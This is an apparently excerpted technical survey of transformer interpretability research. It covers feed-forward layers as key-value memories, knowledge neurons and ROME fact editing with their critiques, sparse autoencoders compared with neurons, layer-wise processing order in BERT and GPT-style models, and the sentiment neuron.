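Each entry in the score columns is the activation multiplied by the dot product of the memory value and the word's output vector:

change in score of word w = f(x · kᵢ) (vᵢ · e_w)

The second factor never changes, so neuron 1 always favours "cat" when it is active, and the text determines only how strongly. With a residual vector of (1, 0), the activations would be 1 and 2, and the layer would favour "the" instead. With (−1, 0), neither key would match and the layer would add nothing.

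### What activates the neurons

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer decoder trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in total, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to graduate students in NLP, who looked for patterns shared by at least three of the prefixes.

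The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In most layers, these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, such as all the prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more of the patterns were based on meaning. For example, the top prefixes of one neuron in layer 16 were about television shows but shared no obvious wording.

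Removing words from the prefixes supported this division. Across 1,600 neurons, removing the last word changed the activation more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last word was smaller in the upper layers.

The result is weaker than "a pattern for every neuron" suggests. A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's top 25 prefixes, only one person judged each neuron, and the study didn't compare the neurons with random vectors. The top prefixes are also extreme cases. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or roughly ten million in the training data. Its top 25 show what it responds to most strongly, but not what it does on the others.

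### What the neurons predict

If a neuron stores a prediction, its memory value should promote the word that follows its pattern. Geva and colleagues multiplied each memory value by the output matrix and compared the highest-scoring word with the word that came next in the prefix that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, while random guesses from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words would match 0.0004% of the time.

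That baseline is too easy to beat. Common words make up several per cent of English text, so a memory value that favours "the" would often match by chance. Comparing each memory value with another neuron's top prefix would have been a fairer test.

Individual cases are more convincing. Geva and colleagues looked at the 100 memory values that most strongly favoured a single word. One of these, in layer 15, favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of its neuron's top 50 prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Even in this selected group, only 46 values had a top word that followed at least one of their neuron's top 50 prefixes.

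The failure in low layers has two possible explanations. Those layers may use different coordinates from the output, which is also a problem for the logit lens. Or their neurons may write information for later layers to use, and that information need not resemble the next word.

### How the predictions combine

A single neuron rarely determines what a layer predicts. Geva and colleagues compared the top word of each layer's output with the top word of each of its memory values on 4,000 new prefixes. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the memory values' top words in at least 68% of cases. In 60% of the cases with a match, the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of". The model may store a few frequent continuations in single neurons and produce the rest by combining many neurons.

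Geva and colleagues also applied the output matrix to the residual stream, as nostalgebraist had done four months earlier in a post that they don't cite. About a third of the model's final predictions already ranked first in the lowest few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top word, the new one had usually ranked first in neither the layer's own output nor the earlier residual stream. They suggested that the layer might work by ruling out the current top word.

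### Raising some words or lowering others

In their follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked annotators to look at the 30 words each memory value favours most. They used 160 memory values from the same 16-layer model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2. One GPT-2 memory value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", while another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom".

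This time they also had annotators look at random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real memory values. In the 16-layer model, annotators could assign 55.1% of the top words of real values to some concept, against 22.7% for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%. People evidently see patterns in noise, which is a reason to discount the 2020 annotations somewhat. But hardly any of the patterns in the random vectors concerned meaning or grammar.

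Single memory values were also easier to interpret than a layer's whole output. Annotators could assign only 19.7% of the output's top words to a concept in the 16-layer model and 11.8% in GPT-2, not counting punctuation and very common words.

To see how these vectors change a prediction, Geva and colleagues took the ten largest contributions in each layer and recorded the scores they gave to two kinds of word. One kind rose to the top and stayed there until the end. The other lost first place. These are the average scores in a 24-layer GPT-2:

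| Word | Highest score from any of the ten | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose to the top and stayed | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Lost first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A word that lost first place got a mean score close to zero, so it seems to have lost mainly because other words gained. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work by promoting words. However, only the differences between scores matter, so zero is not a natural boundary between promoting and demoting. Some neurons in the last few layers also sharply lowered the top word's score.

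To get causal evidence, they picked by hand ten memory values in GPT-2 that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten values chosen with an automatic toxicity score lowered the share of toxic completions only to 52.7%.

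### The same formula in the circuits framework

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave a formula for a neuron's direct effect on word scores near the end of their paper on transformer circuits. In the notation used here, it is

effect of neuron i = vᵢ U

where U is the output embedding matrix. This is the projection that Geva and colleagues had applied to memory values a year earlier. Only in the last feed-forward layer is this the neuron's whole effect, apart from the final normalisation.

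Elhage and colleagues paired it with formulas for a neuron's input. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the neuron's input weights shows which tokens activate it directly. Inserting an attention head's value and output matrices between the two shows which tokens activate it when that head attends to them. The NLP papers had instead used example texts to infer what activates a neuron.

They reported few results from applying these formulas. They wrote that they had had "much less success" with feed-forward layers than with attention, and called this a major weakness of their work. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. This sounds much like the shallow patterns that Geva found in low layers. They also saw hints of neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Such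 neurons may erase information from the residual stream to make room, which the idea of promoting words doesn't cover.

Dar and colleagues later used the same formula to project GPT-2's weights. By February 2023, the follow-up notes to Elhage's paper also cited a neuron that Miller and Neo had found for the word "an".

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Other NLP researchers asked whether the memories contain facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each feed-forward neuron at the masked position:

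score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(α w̄) dα

P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is w, and w̄ is its normal activation. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation grows from zero to normal, so it equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching off that one neuron.

Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly on most versions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number partly reflects their method, because they adjusted a threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five.

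Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for high activation alone had almost no effect. The increase from doubling is more informative than the drop from zeroing, which is partly circular because the score used to choose the neurons already measures what happens when they are switched off.

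The neurons were also specific to particular facts. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. On sentences from the web, a fact's neurons were much more active when the sentence contained the whole fact with the answer masked than when it contained only the first part of the fact with a random word masked. But this difference could arise because the model expects the name of a city, even if it doesn't know that the answer is Dublin.

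Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing the memory values directly:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here *t* and *t′* are the embeddings of the old and new answers. The edit made BERT give the new answer in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. This fits the promotion account, since the edit adds a large multiple of a word's vector to a vector the layer already adds. The result is therefore better evidence about how to promote a word than about where BERT stores a fact.

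### Editing facts in GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in the largest GPT-2 with a method called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle", and saved its internal vectors.
2. They ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made it lose the answer.
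3. They repeated the noisy run but restored some of the saved vectors at one token, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the position where the model predicts the answer.

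They tested this by rewriting one layer's output matrix, a method they named ROME. Their memory key is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, whereas Geva's is the input weights of a single neuron. Let k* be the pattern that the subject produces, *v* the layer's current output for it, and v* an output that leads to the new answer. In simplified form, the edit changes the output for any pattern *k* by

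(v* − v) (k · k*) / (k* · k*)

The output for k* becomes v*. The output for a pattern at right angles to k* doesn't change, and the output for a pattern with half the overlap changes half as much. The full method also accounts for how activations vary together on Wikipedia text, so that it disturbs other memories less.

On a standard test, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence alone is weak evidence of a good edit. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test with false statements. On that test, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without affecting other subjects, while the alternatives failed at one or the other. The edit leaves a trace, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple form of the change to identify the edited layer.

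### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little relationship between causal tracing results and where edits succeed, although edits should work best where tracing points if it finds where a fact is stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer decoder, already knew. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

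ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Scores this high may leave too little variation to show a correlation, but they also weaken the original argument. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also found little relation with other editing methods and measures of success. Causal tracing is still evidence about which vectors carry information, but their result removes the support it seemed to get from editing.

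Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the memories hold facts. They applied Dai's method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them. The neuron looks more like a record of which words occur together than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons reversed BERT's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form in at most 5.2% of cases.

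ROME's edits were similarly narrow. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

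Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A model might store a fact separately for each direction and wording, so that editing one copy would leave the others unchanged. That would still be a memory, but a much more literal one than the phrase "stored facts" suggests. It would also fit the original description by Geva and colleagues, in which the layers pair patterns in text with likely next words.

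Recent papers still use the stronger claim. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that also process images. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) replaces the feed-forward layer with an explicit memory, but still cites model editing as evidence that facts have a location. *MemoryLLM* (2026) takes the memory idea further by training feed-forward layers on the embeddings of single tokens, without context, so that they always retrieve the same thing for a given token.

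### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Circuits researchers meanwhile turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few items in a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ ReLU(x W_enc + b) W_dec + c

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, in which one matrix detects patterns and another supplies vectors to add up. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore asked whether the autoencoder is any easier to understand than the neurons already in the model. They also tested transcoders, which learn to imitate a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

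In recent models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, each feed-forward neuron matches the input against two separate vectors and multiplies the results. This activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then lowers the scores of the words that its memory value would otherwise promote. The layer's output is still a sum of memory values weighted by their activations.

The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation score measures how well a language model can describe a feature (a neuron or a dictionary item) and then use the description to predict when the feature is active. The probing score measures how well a classifier can detect properties such as sentiment from a few features. The separation score measures how well features keep apart attributes that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

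| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Separation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of the output's variance kept | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders have very little advantage, since most differences are small compared with the variation between test settings. The explanation scores cast some doubt on that conclusion, because ordinary neurons beat the untrained network by only 0.031, while the autoencoder beats it by 0.103. Using only the ten most active neurons closes most of the gap but keeps just 16% of the variance in the layer's output. Neurons do have the clear advantage that the model itself uses them, so they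 can't be artifacts of a second network.

That risk may be real. Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the transcoder's vectors with those of the memory values, and 66% of the transcoder's vectors had no close counterpart. The comparison doesn't show whether the transcoder split the neurons' vectors into simpler parts or learned features that the original layer doesn't have.

One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind from their top ten texts, without knowing where they came from. Of the 50 neurons, 8 responded to a concept, 6 to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and 36 to nothing recognisable. The sparse autoencoder had 35 uninterpretable features and the transcoder had 23. Geva's annotators had found a pattern for every neuron they examined, but they could list several patterns for one neuron and needed only three matching prefixes for each pattern, while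 Ye's annotator needed a clear pattern for the feature as a whole.

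## The order of processing across layers

Memory keys in a decoder's lower layers mostly match surface patterns, while keys in higher layers more often match patterns of meaning. NLP researchers had reported a similar order in BERT in 2019. They compared it to the classical NLP pipeline, in which one program tags parts of speech, the next parses the sentence, and later ones work out who did what to whom. Circuits researchers later proposed stages of processing for decoders, relying more on experiments that delete or alter parts of the model.

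### Locating linguistic tasks in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks and kept BERT itself frozen. Information about a task may lie in several layers, so they gave each probe a learned mixture of layers:

mixture = γ Σ s_ℓ x_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and x₀ is its embedding. The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to one, and γ is a scaling factor. Training sets all of these together with the probe. The average layer under these weights is the task's centre of gravity:

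centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s_ℓ

For a second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first had only layer 0, the next had layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in F1 score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a probe scores 80 from the embeddings alone, then 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) / 15 = 1.4.

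These are the results for six of the tasks in the larger BERT, which has 24 layers:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Phrases | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Named entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |

The expected layers follow the classical order, except that named entities come before dependencies. The centres of gravity differ much less between tasks. Equal weights on all layers would give a centre of gravity of 12, and every task except coreference has one within two layers of that.

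Tenney and colleagues also tracked how the probes' predictions for single sentences changed across layers. In one sentence, "china today" is the name of a news organisation. The predicted label for "today" changed from a common noun to part of a name in layers 3 to 5, and from a date to an organisation in layers 4 to 5. In layers 6 to 9, the probes began to label the organisation as the one performing the action, which is consistent with the pipeline order.

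The order was different in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the thing acted on, but they only changed its label from a place to a sports team in layers 3 to 7. So the usual order holds on average over many sentences, but a single sentence can depart from it.

### What training adds and removes

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) probed each layer of the smaller BERT separately, using ten tasks sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. The table gives the accuracy on six of the tasks, in per cent.

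| Task | Type | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 94.2 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 71.3 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 7 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 74.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 9 |
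| Randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 12 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT represents surface information in its lower layers, syntax in its middle layers and meaning in its upper layers. Their results clearly support the claim about surface information, but the other two claims are doubtful because tense is easy to decode from layer 6 onwards and the two syntactic tasks peak at different depths.

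When applied to layer 12 of a BERT with random weights, the same probes identified sentence length correctly in 90.9% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the trained model. Training therefore adds linguistic information but also removes some information, or at least makes it harder to decode.

In another test, a probe predicted whether a masked verb should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, the probe reached 90.9% accuracy at layer 1. With one such noun, accuracy was only 40.4% at layer 1 but rose to 75.7% at layer 8, which is good evidence that depth helps with harder cases. With four such nouns, even the best layer reached only 48.9%, no better than chance.

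Neither study could show whether the order comes from the transformer's design or from BERT's training task. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, varied only the task. They trained six-layer models to translate, predict the next word, or fill in masked words, using the same sentences, architecture and starting weights for each task. They then estimated the mutual information between a token and its vector, which is how much the vector reduces uncertainty about which token it came from. To do this, they sorted 5 million vectors into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster labels in place of the vectors.

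- In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell slightly from layer to layer. The decoder that writes the translation still needs to know what the word was.
- In the next-word model, it fell much further. Information about the next token increased at the same time.
- In the fill-in-the-blank model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues describe the last case as two phases. The model first gathers context and loses some information about the token, then reconstructs the token. The same pattern appeared when they checked which vectors were close together, so it doesn't depend on the clustering. It also fits Jawahar's results, where accuracy at identifying which word a sentence contains rises from 42.8% at layer 11 to 49.1% at layer 12.

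A year before nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Voita and colleagues had described a similar pattern in the next-word model, whose vectors gradually lose information about the current token and gain information about the next one. They also split each word's grammatical label into a part that depends on the words before it and a part that depends on the words after it. The model first built up the part that depends on earlier words, then dropped it as it formed the part that depends on later words.

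Models trained on different tasks differed much more than models trained from different random initializations. So at least some of the order in the upper layers comes from what the model is trained to output, and BERT's upper layers are a poor guide to GPT-2's.

### Doubts about the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the 2019 claims statistically. Across Tenney's eight tasks, the pipeline order had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer but only 0.32 with the centre of gravity. The second correlation is low largely because the last two tasks in the order, which are not in the table above, have centres of gravity below 13.

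The 0.93 looks impressive, but Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer doesn't really measure where processing happens. For every task, the largest gain came from one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came from the very first. The tasks differ mainly in how widely the remaining gains are spread. Suppose a task gets half its gain from layer 1 and the other half evenly from all 24 layers. Its expected layer is then

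0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.75

which is slightly higher than the figure for semantic roles, although no layer near the seventh does anything special. A high expected layer may just mean that many layers each help a little.

They also found that adding a layer often lowered a probe's score, even though it gave the probe strictly more information. Tenney and colleagues had attributed this to overfitting. If so, the scores reflect both what BERT encodes and how well the probe learns.

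For Jawahar's ten tasks, the rank correlation between the best layer and the order from surface to semantic was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which can weight different layers and tokens in each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starting points. With GridLoc, the correlations were 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks. For six of the ten tasks, the layer with the most weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of more than one layer. The choice of token was much steadier. To identify tense, for example, the probe consistently picked out the verb.

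This is a convincing case against separate layers for syntax and meaning, but a less convincing one against any order at all, because Niu and colleagues concede that some of the "semantic" tasks, such as tense and the number of the subject, are arguably grammatical. If those tasks are mislabeled, the two groups can't separate cleanly across layers, even if BERT does process syntax before meaning.

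A single task can involve many layers. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT. They found a broadly similar progression, but information about parts of speech was spread across different parts of the network.

A more general objection is that a probe may decode something the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse BERT gets at predicting words. For coarse parts of speech in unmasked text, removal did the most damage at layer 11, even though an ordinary probe could decode them at every layer with more than 80% accuracy. When the word was masked, it did the most damage at layer 3. For named entities, the late layers mattered most, which roughly agrees with Tenney's results.

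In some layers, removing a property even improved BERT's predictions. A probe's accuracy at a given layer is evidently a poor indicator of whether the model uses the property there.

### Deleting and swapping layers in decoders

If each layer of a decoder did one fixed step of a pipeline, skipping a step or changing the order should severely damage the output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They either deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream passed to the next layer unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. They then ran the altered models on a million tokens and compared the outputs with those of the original models.

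The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy when one layer was deleted or two were swapped, and models with more layers were more robust. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it made the predictions almost useless. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

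The additive residual stream helps to explain this. If f₁ and f₂ are the changes that two neighbouring layers make to a vector *x*, the normal order gives

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and the swapped order gives

x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x))

Swapping two adjacent layers leaves the output nearly the same if neither layer's contribution depends much on the other's. Good performance after a swap therefore suggests that neighbouring layers are largely independent. It doesn't show that layer 20 could function before layer 5, because a swap moves each layer by only one place.

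Belrose and colleagues had already found that only the first layer was crucial, and noted that the same is true of image networks with residual connections. Lad and colleagues cite several earlier studies that removed layers from models like BERT, one of which found that dropping the final layers preserves most of the performance. Belrose and colleagues did not know of any attempt to delete layers from an ordinary transformer, so the NLP community seems to have run these experiments first without the circuits community noticing.

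### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

1. **Detokenisation.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The first layer acts almost as an extension of the embedding.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up information about the text. Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
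3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many neurons jointly raise the scores of plausible next tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the prediction takes its final form.

Detokenisation is necessary because the pieces of a split word may mean little separately. Lad and colleagues looked for it by measuring the share of attention going to the previous five tokens, which was highest in the early layers. They also compared sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 connected the pieces of the word, with the last piece attending most strongly to the first, and this pattern was absent from the other sequences.

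Most of the evidence for the third stage concerns timing. Neurons that promote words become more common around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the model's depth. Over the same layers, the logit lens predictions quickly approach the final output. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token was "ing", and probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron. This is weak evidence that the neurons work as an ensemble, since a probe with more inputs usually does better anyway.

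Predictions sometimes become less confident in the last stage. The logit lens showed this in the final layers of some Pythia models, so the suppressing neurons may also correct overconfidence.

Only the deletion and swapping experiments intervened on whole layers, and they mainly distinguished the first and last layers from the middle ones. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from attention weights, neuron counts and the logit lens, none of which shows what a layer does. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that stages can overlap. A 2019 NLP experiment that they cite offers some independent support. Press, Smith and Levy rearranged the attention and feed-forward layers of decoders and got the best results with more attention layers near the bottom and more feed-forward layers near the top.

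### Steps in recalling a fact

Averages over a million tokens can hide how a model handles any one kind of prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced one task, factual recall, through the layers of the largest GPT-2, which has 48, and GPT-J, which has 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They describe three steps in how the models recall the answer.

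First, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that vector and took the top 50 words. They then calculated what share of these also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

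They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token to zero. Removing early feed-forward outputs lowered the share of related words in layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. The related words therefore come mainly from the early feed-forward layers, though the test measures what can be read from the subject with the lens, not whether the model still answers correctly.

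Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. Third, the last token collects the answer from the subject. To find out when these steps happen, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to certain tokens, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject, even when they varied the order of the two in the prompt.

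Attention retrieves the answer more often than the feed-forward layers do. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced attention's rate to 30.2%. When attention produced the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so the heads select it from many related words rather than copying the top one.

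The first step also has to come before the third. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors in later attention layers with those from an early layer, attention produced the answer up to 50% less often. Doing the same with the other tokens had a weaker effect. This is stronger evidence for a sequence than layer-by-layer probing, because it shows that a later step depends on the result of an earlier one.

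These steps extend Meng and colleagues' 2022 account, in which middle feed-forward layers recall facts and attention then moves them. They also complicate it, because attention heads store some of the information about the subject. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention produced the answer, a head's value and output matrices linked a subject token to that answer.

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-style models but finds that attention matters more in models built like Qwen. Two decoders can therefore both recall that Apple owns Beats Music but use different components or use them in a different order.

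### Comparing the two accounts

| Depth | BERT | Decoders | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Sentence length and the words themselves are easy to decode | Heads join neighbouring pieces of words, and the model fails without the first layer | Close |
| Lower and middle layers | Phrases and verb agreement become easier to decode | Feed-forward layers add information about the subject, and probes improve | Partial |
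| Middle and upper layers | Coreference improves gradually over many layers | Attention collects the answer, and neurons promote possible next tokens | Loose |
| Last layers | The vector regains the identity of the masked word | The vector settles on the next token | Similar function, different content |

The early layers match because, in both kinds of model, each token's embedding contains no information about neighbouring tokens, so the model has to combine tokens before it can do much else. In Voita's fill-in-the-blank model, information about neighbouring words increased up to the second layer and then declined, which fits the local attention that Lad and colleagues saw in decoders.

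The last layers of a decoder and of BERT have different targets. At "France", a decoder has to predict the next token, so its vector there can lose information about "France" itself, except where later tokens need it. BERT has to output the word at the same position, so it must preserve or recover the word if it is visible and infer it from the context on both sides if it is masked.

In both cases, though, the model first gathers context and then prepares its output. This broad description holds despite the objections to the pipeline, because it doesn't require a separate layer for syntax or meaning.

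The comparison is weakest in the middle rows, because most of the evidence on BERT comes from linguistic probes, while much of the evidence on decoders comes from interventions on facts and predictions. None of these studies deleted BERT's middle layers to see whether coreference failed, or used Geva's method to trace "Beats Music" through BERT.

### Recent evidence on depth

Newer work supports an order of steps within a task more than it supports a fixed set of stages across layers. In the Jacobian lens example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Mars" appeared in an earlier layer than "red", but those are steps towards one answer, and another prompt could need different steps in the same layers.

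Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tested whether the smallest GPT-2 processes sentiment in the classical order. The hypothesis was that early layers detect positive and negative words and middle layers then adjust for context such as negation or sarcasm. Hatua copied one layer's activations from one sentence into a contrasting sentence and measured the change in the output of a sentiment probe on the final layer.

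The results supported only the first part. In layers 0 to 3, the effect of a sentiment word hardly depended on the sentence around it. But no kind of change to the context had its largest effect in the middle layers. Eight kinds had their largest effect in layer 11, the last layer, and the others in layers 0 to 2.

This is weak evidence against a neat three-part pipeline in GPT-2. The probe read the final layer, so changes made there reached it directly, which could explain some of the late peak. Some of the changes meant to alter context only replaced a positive word with a negative one. Hatua also reports that layers 9 to 11 had the three largest effects for 13 of the 15 kinds of change, which is hard to reconcile with so many of those kinds peaking in the first three layers.

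## Single neurons with a recognisable job

Both communities have looked for single neurons whose behaviour a person can sum up in a few words, such as "active on the names of months". NLP researchers began with recurrent networks, before BERT existed. Circuits researchers began with image models, where some neurons seemed to do several unrelated things, and this made them wary of neurons in language models for years.

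The two communities often use the word "neuron" differently. In a recurrent network, a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state, the single vector that the network updates as it processes a text. Many NLP studies of BERT likewise call each of the 768 coordinates of a token's vector a neuron. Circuits researchers usually mean a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to give one unit a whole job. No such function is applied to each coordinate of the residual stream, so a coordinate with a recognisable job is more surprising there.

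### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state whether a review was positive, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons.

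A threshold on a single neuron classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. The network learned to track sentiment without being given sentiment labels, presumably because happy and angry customers write different things, so tracking sentiment helps to predict the text.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some negative ones still contained a positive sentence. This is better evidence than the classification score because it shows that the neuron affects what the network writes.

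### Ranking neurons across separately trained models

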